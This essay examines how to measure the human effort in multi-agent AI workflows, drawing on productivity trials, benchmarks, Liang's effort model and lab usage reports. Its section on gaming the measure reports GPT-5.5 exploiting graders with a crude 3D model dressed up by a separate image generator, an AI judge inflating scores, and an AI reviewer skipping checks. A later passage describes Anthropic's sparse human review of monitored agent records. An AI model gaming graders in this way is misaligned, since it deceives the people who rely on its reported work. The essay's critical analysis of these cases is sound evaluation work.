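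When a checker rejects a bad proof, it does not show whether the task was badly divided. Zhou (2026) points out in *Maestro* that an agent may fail to prove a lemma because it needs guidance, because the lemma is false, or because the division that produced the lemma was a mistake. Earlier systems could not distinguish these cases and kept splitting the lemma into smaller pieces until the budget ran out. In Maestro, agents report why they failed, and a coordinator that sees the whole proof can correct the lemma or withdraw a whole branch and plan it again. Using Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 34 of 48 recent research theorems, compared with 19 for an ordinary coding agent with the same model.

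The same habit would help with the supplier report. An agent that cannot find a credit rating for supplier 17 might report only "not found", or might explain that supplier 17 is a subsidiary and only its parent company has a rating. With the second answer, the orchestrator can change the assignment and check whether other suppliers have the same problem.

### Team size

The software engineer Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a software project can slow it down. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for a similar effect in teams of 1 to 32 agents building eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Token use per agent fell at first, reached a minimum at about eight agents, which Wu and colleagues call the efficient size, and then rose.

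That conclusion is doubtful, because total token use rose with team size, and a single agent used the fewest. Suppose one agent needs 8,000 tokens to build an application and eight agents need 40,000. Use per agent falls from 8,000 to 5,000, but the application takes five times as many tokens. The team-size experiment also didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications, so it gives no reason to prefer eight agents to two or twenty.

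Wu and colleagues measured quality separately, on five applications. A team led by a coordinator completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older multi-agent system, but used four times as many tokens. In a comparison with Claude Code working as a single agent, the team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%. The team used a similar number of tokens but took about a third longer. Five applications are too few to tell whether a difference that small is real.

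Kim and colleagues measured how success changed as teams grew to nine agents. An older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. The best size depends on the model and on how its agents communicate, and the work by 1,000 agents on Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that the task matters even more.

### Who decides where to cut

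Orchestrators now make many of the decisions that a project manager would once have made, such as which parts can run in parallel. Maestro's coordinator can also undo its own plan. The orchestrator's capability may matter less than people expect. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a centralised team did better with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, an INSEAD working paper, claims that failures in 1,642 records of agent runs fit almost perfectly into categories of problems every organisation has to solve. Categories that broad would fit most failures, but the comparison is useful because it suggests which decisions should stay with whoever knows the work's purpose.

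One of these is where to divide the work. The analyst could give each agent one supplier, as before, or one topic across all forty. An agent that studies a whole firm may notice that it has a low price and a weak balance sheet. An agent that collects all forty prices is more likely to apply one definition throughout, but it won't see the balance sheets. The same agent should handle both sides of the comparisons that matter most, and the analyst is better placed than the orchestrator to know which ones the head of purchasing will rely on. A sensible compromise is to research by supplier and then have one agent review the whole price column.

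The analyst also has to decide what all the parts must share. It can help to have two agents separately write all three of the profiles that the analyst requests before releasing all forty agents. If the two give different figures for the same item and both are correct, that points to a definition missing from the interface. This check would take perhaps half an hour of the six hours available, and would probably have exposed the confusion over duty before it reached forty profiles.

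Some conflicts will still appear when the parts come together. An orchestrator can settle those that depend only on evidence, for example by preferring this year's accounts to last year's. Evidence can't settle the dispute over duty, because both agents had their facts right. An experienced buyer would know that the company can usually reclaim value-added tax but not import duty, so duty belongs in the comparison. The orchestrator should therefore send the analyst a list of the conflicts it found, including those it settled itself, because a merged table with a single price column would not show that anyone had to choose.

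## How can the quality of the whole workflow be measured, human time included?

The analyst spends perhaps twenty minutes settling the import duty question and the other conflicts on the orchestrator's list. To find out whether forty agents were worth using, the company has to compare the value of the finished report with all the time the analyst spent on it, including those twenty minutes.

Measuring the accuracy of each part is a poor substitute for measuring the whole workflow. In the duty example, both prices were right by their own definitions, but the ranking was wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch sets for its staff. The next month, in *How good are Fable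 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the employee standard. Work that earns two thirds of the marks may save its user much less than two thirds of the effort, because someone has to find what is wrong.

Counting outputs is also misleading, because an output has no value until somebody can use it. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a team whose members each produced more with AI than their colleagues could absorb. One member wrote that AI is "a multiplier for personal work, not team work". The paper presents this as a hypothesis because it had no comparison that could show cause and effect.

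### Value per hour of human work

A better measure starts with the value of the correct outputs that someone accepts, and subtracts the cost of escaped errors and of computing. It then divides the result by the human time:

(value of correct accepted outputs − cost of escaped errors − computing) ÷ (hours of specification, checking and repair).

Suppose the analyst can produce the supplier report in two ways. In the broad version, the analyst writes a short specification and skims all forty profiles. In the careful version, the analyst cuts the list to the 25 most promising suppliers, defines the terms properly and checks the important figures against their sources. The amounts below are illustrative.

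| | Broad | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles accepted | 40 | 25 |
| Correct | 34 | 24 |
| Wrong | 6 | 1 |
| Value of correct profiles, at €100 each | €3,400 | €2,400 |
| Cost of escaped errors, at €400 each | €2,400 | €400 |
| Computing | €200 | €200 |
| Value left | €800 | €1,800 |
| Hours specifying, checking and repairing | 0.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 4 | 1.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 6 |
| Value per human hour | €200 | €300 |

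The broad set-up produces 10 profiles an hour and the careful one about 4, but the careful set-up's output is worth 50% more per hour.

The result depends on the cost of an escaped error, which is the figure the company knows least about. Instead of guessing, the company can calculate the cost at which the two set-ups are equally good, here €325. The purchasing department then only has to decide whether a wrong profile usually costs more or less than that. *Counting the Bandages* applies the same idea to time. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03) to fix.

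Value per hour can also favour doing too little. If an escaped error cost €250, the broad set-up would earn €425 an hour and the careful one €325, but the careful report would be worth €250 more in total. The broad set-up would then be better only if the analyst could spend the two hours saved on other work worth at least €125 an hour. The ratio also becomes meaningless as human time approaches zero, because a nearly worthless report that took the analyst one minute gets an enormous score. It is therefore sensible to report the total value and the hours alongside the ratio.

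### Review and repair

When nobody can put a price on the output, the company can at least estimate how long it takes to get an acceptable one. OpenAI did this with *GDPval*, its benchmark of professional tasks. In its calculation, an expert checks a model's draft, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the task by hand. The expected human time is

checking time + chance of rejection × time to do it by hand.

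If a task takes 7 hours by hand, checking a model's draft takes 1 hour and the expert accepts half of the drafts, the average time per task is 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours. A task takes 1 hour if the expert accepts the draft and 8 hours if the expert rejects it and does the work by hand. The model saves time only if the expert accepts more than one draft in seven, because checking seven drafts takes as long as doing one task by hand.

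In OpenAI's data, the average task took an expert 404 minutes by hand and 109 minutes to check, so the expert would have to accept at least 27% of drafts to save any time. OpenAI treated a draft as acceptable if graders preferred it to an expert's own work, which happened 39% of the time for GPT-5. At that rate, counting the few minutes the model needed, the expert would be 1.12 times as fast as when working by hand. GPT-4o, whose drafts won only 12.5% of the time, would have slowed the expert down. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out the time spent checking.

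The 1.12 speedup is probably too low. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing drafts most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version, and a draft with one bad table rarely needs to be redone from scratch. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that if every draft were acceptable or took no time to fix, the expert would be 3.56 times as fast. A better model can move the true speedup towards that limit, but only quicker checking can raise the limit much.

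The calculation also assumes that the expert never accepts a bad draft. Suppose half the drafts are good, and the expert wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones and accepts 30% of the bad ones. The expert then accepts 60% of drafts, and the average time falls from 4.5 hours to 3.8, but 15 of every 100 tasks now end in a bad output that somebody uses. The time saved is less than five hours per bad output, so if fixing one takes longer than that on average, the expert's mistakes add more time than they save.

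### A fair comparison

The most reliable source for the numbers in these calculations is an experiment. Suppose the purchasing department has a year's worth of supplier comparisons to make and wants to know whether teams of agents help.

1. Before starting, the department lists the tasks and writes down what counts as an acceptable report, what an error costs and which result will decide the matter.
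2. It assigns the tasks at random to a person working alone, the best single agent working alone, a person with that agent, or a person with many agents. The best single agent gets the same computing budget as the team.
3. It records all the human time each report takes, including the time of colleagues who answer questions or correct mistakes.
4. Experts grade the reports with one set of criteria, without knowing how anyone produced them.
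5. Some months later, the department looks at what happened to the decisions based on each report.

If the department let staff choose when to use agents, they would probably choose the tasks that suit agents, and the agents would look better than they are. Random assignment prevents this. Comparing the combination with people working alone and agents working alone shows whether it is better than either. Comparing one agent with many shows whether the extra agents help, which a comparison with an unaided person cannot show.

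Several details can still spoil the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the unaided group may use freely available AI tools anyway. It also advises giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for one, so that the effect of a better screen layout isn't mistaken for an effect of the AI. Hiding the source of the work from graders can also be difficult. *GDPval*'s graders saw unlabelled files, but some may have guessed the source because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person.

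The department would also need many tasks, because completion times vary so much. *Counting the Bandages* estimates that a trial with 246 programming tasks could reliably detect only a difference of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would require about 1,350. The department could therefore hope to find only large differences.

### METR's two trials

METR ran a trial of 246 tasks between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, as restated in a later update (METR, 2026).

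The developers thought AI was making them faster, but they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points. This is a good reason to record times instead of asking people to estimate them. METR (2026), introducing its own survey on the effects of AI tools, acknowledges that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

The 19% slowdown is for the typical task. *Counting the Bandages* reanalysed the same data and found that AI raised total hours by 24%, because times with AI varied more and a few very long tasks added a lot to the total. The trial doesn't show how often AI helped, because each developer did each task only once, either with or without AI, and nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. The data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

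METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and newer tools. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. The missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, so METR thinks the true gain was larger. A milder version of the problem may have affected the first trial, since *I was one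 of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes holding back important or daunting tasks.

Working with several agents also made tasks harder to time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and then couldn't say how long each task had taken them. This will affect any trial that times tasks one by one. METR is considering alternatives such as short, intensive experiments, fixed tasks, or having each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. The last would stop developers from holding back particular tasks but would make recruitment even harder. A company could avoid part of the problem by randomly assigning whole weeks to work with or without AI and counting each week's hours and finished work, though people might save their hardest tasks for the weeks with AI.

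### When people and AI work together

METR's trials mostly measured speed, but faster work may be worse. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that AI was worth using here only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. On ordinary tasks in the same research, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better work.

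Averages over many studies can hide this variation. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI did better on average than people alone. People alone are an easier baseline to beat than AI alone. If the AI does better without the person, involving the person adds time and lowers quality.

Ju and Aral's own experiment, from October 2024, is one of the few that followed the work into use. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent, and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent, based on GPT-4o, could write text, choose images and send messages. People working with it each produced 50% more advertisements than people working with another person. Independent raters preferred their text but found their images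 slightly worse. Their advertisements were also more alike.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times. They found no significant difference between the two groups in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long readers stayed. Since the advertisements were about equally good, the extra 50% is a real gain per hour of human work, as long as the think tank can use more advertisements. A pair of people still made about a third more advertisements than one person with an agent. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it did not measure how much the agent added to what one person could do without it.

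There is much less evidence on one person directing several agents. The experiment by Long and colleagues tested a better display for keeping track of agents, and every participant could use several agents. *TeamBench* (2026) includes a human study with more suitable groups: one person alone, one person with two agents, and three people. However, it had only 11 sessions with three people, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. There still seems to be no trial that randomly gives people one agent or many and then follows the finished work.

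### The best agent alone

The most realistic evidence for the baseline in which an agent works without help comes from freelance work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of the same name with 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human judges compare the agent's finished files with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's work.

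When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Import AI (2026) reported that the best rate had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives that figure as 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 8.3%. Newer models have appeared since and may well do better. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so a company can't simply give agents the short jobs and keep the long ones.

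The average project took a professional about 25 hours. By OpenAI's formula, with a success rate of 15.8%, trying the agent first would save a client time only if checking its work took less than about four hours. If checking took 27% as long as doing the work, as in *GDPval*, the client would spend 11% more time than without the agent. But few clients would try the agent on every project and redo every failure from scratch. They would soon learn which kinds of project agents do well, and would repair some of the failures.

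*GDPval* reports much better results. In 2025, graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's outputs to be at least as good as an expert's. Its tasks are different, and they also come with all the background they need. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the instructions to less than half their length. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in both benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do whole jobs. Someone has already done much of the work of specifying these tasks, and neither benchmark's score includes the time that took.

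### How people and agents can game the measure

Rewarding people for value per hour gives them a reason to raise the figure without improving the work. The easiest way is to check less. If nobody looks for escaped errors in the supplier report, all the accepted profiles count as correct. The broad set-up then appears to earn €950 an hour and the careful one €383, which reverses the true order. The analyst could also keep only the easy suppliers, or leave the head of purchasing to find and correct mistakes in hours that nobody records.

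Errors may also surface outside the organisation that made them. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Carl Benedikt Frey, Social Europe, 2026) describes a court filing by Sullivan & Cromwell that contained invented citations and other AI errors. The firm's own review missed the errors, and the opposing lawyers found them. The filing would have appeared to save time if judged by the firm's internal records.

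Agents can exploit weaknesses in the grading. One *Remote Labor Index* project called for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and produced an attractive picture with a separate image generator. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. Its rate for Opus 4.8 was also more than double the human figure, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. A company that relied on such a judge would think its agents were improving much faster than they were.

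An inflated score does further damage if it leads reviewers to check less. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with an AI reviewer that could look up figures in company accounts. When 30% of drafts contained an error and the reviewer knew it, no errors got through. When the instructions gave the error rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up no figures for 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. The experiment used a single model and gives no direct evidence about people, but a company that passes an agent's track record on to its reviewers should first make sure the record is accurate.

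Hidden samples make this kind of gaming harder. After the analyst has accepted the profiles, a colleague picks some at random and checks them from scratch. Because the sample is chosen after the work is done, neither the analyst nor the agents can take extra care over those profiles alone. If 6 of the 40 profiles are wrong, a random sample of 10 has an 85% chance of including at least one of them. The colleague should also recheck a few rejected profiles, because rejecting good work wastes time without causing visible errors. The measure should include the time spent on these checks.

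Showing that checking is unnecessary takes far more evidence. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below *q*, the department needs to check about 3 ÷ *q* randomly chosen outputs in a row and find no errors. That means 67 outputs for an error rate of 4.5% and 300 for 1%. The count should start again when the department changes the model or the kind of task.

Later outcomes are useful because even a careful colleague can share the analyst's blind spots. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 37,623 proposed code changes by five commercial agents and by people. Projects later reversed 6.1% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human changes. But nobody assigned the tasks at random, so Codex may have received easier ones. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) raises a similar objection to studies that compare agents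 by how many of their changes projects accept, because the results mix the effects of the model, the tool and the people using it.

Outcomes also arrive slowly and depend partly on luck, and a bad supplier can deliver on time for a year. The company will see late deliveries only from the supplier it chooses, so it can't tell whether another would have done better. It can learn more from the risk ratings, because it can check them for every supplier in the report, including those that never got an order. If the analyst saves all the ratings when the report goes out, the department can compare them a year later with insolvency filings and new credit ratings.

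## Does the human effort needed fall as agents improve?

By the time the department can compare those ratings with what happened to the suppliers, it will have better agents, and it may expect the next report to take the analyst less than six hours. Liang, whose paper also gave the rule for how often to check, argues that better agents reduce the human time needed for each part of a task, but that doubling the size of the task will still double the human time it needs.

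Liang treats a task as a long series of small decisions. A decision is routine if the agent can predict what the person would want. Otherwise it is novel, and the person has to explain. In the supplier report, leaving out fax numbers is routine, while counting import duty as part of the price is novel. Human effort is the total time the person spends specifying the novel decisions, checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into parts that agents can handle. The time for each grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

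In one of Liang's examples, 10% of decisions are novel. If explaining a novel decision takes one unit of effort, explaining the ten novel ones in every 100 decisions takes 10 units. Checking all 100 takes 5 units, at 0.05 each. The agent still gets 7 of the 10 novel decisions wrong after the explanation, along with 5% of the 90 routine ones, which makes 11.5 errors on average. Correcting them takes 23 units, at 2 each. The total is 38 units, or 0.38 per decision. Like Liang's simulation, this total leaves out the effort of dividing the task.

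The next table breaks down Liang's other cases in the same way, in units per decision.

| Case | Specifying | Checking | Correcting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% novel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 30% novel | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 30% novel, better agent | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 80% novel | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 |

The better agent makes fewer errors and catches 80% of them. It cuts total effort by more than half, almost entirely by reducing corrections. Specifying takes as long as before and now makes up over four fifths of the effort. If a decision by hand takes one unit, using the agent takes about twice as long as doing the work by hand when 80% of decisions are novel.

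The results depend heavily on how often the agent fails after an explanation. If it got the explained decisions right as often as routine ones, the first case would take 0.25 units per decision instead of 0.38.

### What the model assumes

Liang acknowledges that the model assumes human effort is proportional to task size. If a fixed share of decisions is novel and each novel decision takes the same effort, total effort has to grow in proportion to the number of decisions. Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and found that effort grew almost exactly in proportion to their size. But every simulated decision took the same effort on average, so Liang could hardly have found anything else.

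Liang also derives that human time either grows in proportion to the size of the task or does not grow at all. If any of the four kinds of effort has a rate above zero, a large enough task will need human time in proportion to its size. Liang calls this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

Human effort can still fall over time. The model compares a large task with a small one for the same agent. If a new agent lowers the rate from 0.38 units per decision to 0.038, a task of 100 decisions takes about 4 units instead of 38. If the company then takes on a task ten times as large, the total goes back up to 38. People end up working less if the rate falls faster than tasks grow, and the model doesn't predict whether it will.

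In another simulation, which leaves out corrections, Liang varied how much of the person's intent the agent could infer. The person's effort fell from 1.05 units per decision when the agent inferred nothing to 0.15 when it inferred 90%, and to 0.06 when it inferred 99%. At 99%, checking accounts for 0.05 of the 0.06 units, so an agent that understood its user almost perfectly would still leave the user to do the checking.

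### Why the best team gets smaller

Liang applies the same reasoning to a team of *n* people who each direct their own agents. The time to finish a task of *E* decisions is

*cE* ÷ *n* + *βn* + *γτn*.

Here *c* is the human effort per decision, *β* is the cost of coordinating with each colleague, *τ* is how many times more each person produces with agents, and *γ* is the cost of integrating that output with everyone else's. A larger team shares out the work but spends more time on coordination and integration. The fastest team has

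*n* = √(*cE* ÷ (*β* + *γτ*))

people. In Liang's example the task has 5,000 decisions. Without AI, each decision takes 1 unit and each colleague adds 0.5, so the best team has √(5,000 ÷ 0.5), or 100, people. Agents that make everyone ten times as productive cut the effort per decision to 0.1, but each colleague now adds 0.5 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.5. The best team is then √(500 ÷ 1.5), or about 18.

Most of this reduction in team size happens because there is less work to share. The best team would have 32 people if coordination took no more effort than before, but it has 18 because colleagues have extra output to integrate. The finishing time falls by less than half, from 100 units to 55. Total human time, which is team size multiplied by finishing time, falls from 10,000 units to 1,000.

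The formula follows from the assumptions, but Liang chose the numbers for illustration rather than measuring them. The prediction also assumes the task stays the same size. A company that used its better agents to attempt a task thirty times as large would again want 100 people. If agents do some of the integrating, as orchestrators already do, each extra colleague adds less than 1.5 units and the best team is larger than 18.

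There is little evidence on how teams have changed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may overstate how many colleagues respondents would actually give up.

### Where proportionality breaks down

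An agent that learned during a task would need fewer explanations over time. Suppose the first decision needs explaining, the second has a one in two chance of needing it, the third one in three, and so on. A task of 100 decisions then needs about 5 explanations, and a task of 1,000 needs about 7.5. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for the result to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned in this way. Agents can achieve part of the same effect by recording corrections in shared notes. But at 0.05 units per decision, checking would still rise from 5 units for the shorter task to 50 for the longer one, so learning would have to make checking unnecessary too.

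One instruction can also settle many decisions. If the analyst decides that import duty belongs in the price, that decision applies whether there are 40 suppliers or 400. Liang accepts this but expects larger tasks to raise new questions at every level, so that human effort grows almost in proportion to the size of the task. The paper's example is an instruction to spend $10,000 on building an app that earns $100,000 a year. The instruction takes one sentence and the result can be checked with one number, but the owner may object to an app that is legally doubtful or will collapse after six months, and may realise this only when an agent proposes one.

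That is convincing for the app, but less so for a task that grows by repetition. Ten times as many suppliers would bring more odd cases, such as mergers, but hardly any new definitions. If the analyst also had to recommend changes to the product, many new questions would arise even with the same forty suppliers. The effort of specification probably depends more on how many kinds of decision a task involves than on the total number of decisions.

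Human effort also falls when machines can check the results. In Liang's formula for this case, with 10% novelty, effort falls from 0.17 units per decision when a machine can check nothing to 0.04 when it can check everything. Liang thinks effort would still grow with the task, because a test can reject a wrong answer without showing what the right one is. Effort often does grow this way in software, where each new feature needs its own tests, but a theorem's statement specifies the whole job however long the proof is.

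### OpenAI's figures

Liang proposed testing the model's prediction that, as agents improve, the effort per decision will fall but total effort will still grow in proportion to the task. OpenAI has since published data that allow a rough version of this test.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The Rundown AI put the October figure at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher.

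OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six stages of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing the results and communicating them. In January, the agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing more of everything, and their work had grown notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model. One team had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because attendance had fallen.

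High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. This measure understates planning, because deciding to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for a project takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI wrote that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention.

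In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without any intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents needed help at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square its chance of unaided success. The longer tasks would then have succeeded unaided 5% of the time in March and 21% in October, but the actual rates were much higher in both months. If we assume the need for help arises at random, the figures imply that a task twice as long needs help only about 1.4 times as often. This is some evidence that the need for help doesn't rise in strict proportion to task length, but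 researchers may hand over long tasks only when they seem to suit agents. The figures also don't show how long each intervention took, and rescuing a long task may take more time.

By the same calculation, the average number of interventions per task roughly halved between March and October. OpenAI cautioned that part of the drop may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

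The kind of work made a larger difference than seven months of progress. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of attempts at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Such code is fairly easy to test, so work that is easy to check can still be too hard for the agent. Liang's model doesn't separate these two difficulties well, because its only measure of how hard a decision is is whether the agent can predict what the person wants.

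People may be intervening more often in total, even with half as many interventions per task, because the agents' working time rose more than fivefold between spring and October. Tasks are also growing. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

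### Seventeen million lines

Checking proofs in mathematics now takes much less human effort. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and he published it as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. No paper accompanied it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). At ten pages an hour, one person would need more than twelve working years to read that much.

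Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean proof of the hypothesis was verified in a day. Experts had already confirmed that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, because it was part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Software did almost everything else. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved Mathlib's version of the statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these checkers checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

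On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general version of the hypothesis. A specialist had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. AI can therefore help people check ordinary written proofs faster too, although finding one mistake is much easier than establishing that there are none.

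Liang expected AI to be very good at using existing knowledge but mediocre at the frontier of research. The year's results in mathematics are evidence against that part of the paper, but they fit better with its definition of novelty, which concerns only what the person wants. Someone who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis will accept any valid one, so they don't have to explain any step, even one that no mathematician had thought of. Liang seems to have treated ideas that are new to science as if they also involved uncertainty about what the person wants.

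People still put a lot of work into finding the proof, which took months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to the Quanta article that Torres summarises. Specifying those results also took almost no effort.

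Checks on the formal proofs don't cover everything people may want to rely on. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI had supplied formal versions of many of its proofs, but not all. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Somebody therefore still has to read the written proof, even when Lean has confirmed the formal one.

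Understanding a proof also takes much longer than checking it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas from Alpöge's 17 million lines. The delay matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to use the ideas elsewhere, but not to someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true.

### Needing less checking and doing less of it

Outside mathematics, human checking can fall simply because people stop doing it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI carries out and how well the company oversees its agents. According to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), automated monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer.

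In Liang's terms, the human checking rate at Anthropic is close to zero. The agents may rarely do anything that needs a person's attention, or the reviewers may only be able to manage about fifty cases. The number of escalated cases doesn't show which explanation is right, but reviewing a random sample of the other records could.

The same summary reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Claude helped produce the ratings, which makes the 26% less certain, but rating error is unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

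Correcting errors and solving routine technical problems therefore seem to take people less time per task than a year ago. Deciding what to pursue has changed less, though this may soon change. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November follow-up criticised the agents' research judgement. When they discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas.

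Academic scientists still put more effort into requests that need expert knowledge. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. This fits Liang's view that human effort is concentrated on the harder judgements. But the messages don't include checking done elsewhere, such as in the laboratory, so the scientists could have done much more checking in total.

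None of these sources measures the hours people spend specifying, checking and correcting. Agent runtime is a poor substitute, because an agent that runs for a day without making progress still adds a full day to the total. Averages also hide large differences between people. In October, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 of AI a day at list prices, almost ten times the median. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, interpreted a similar gap in August as a sign that only a few people were comfortable directing many agents.

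More activity doesn't necessarily mean more progress, either. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on OpenAI's November charts, points out that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off while code and AI use rose steeply. Human attention may limit the number of experiments, but so may the supply of computing power, which OpenAI names as a constraint.

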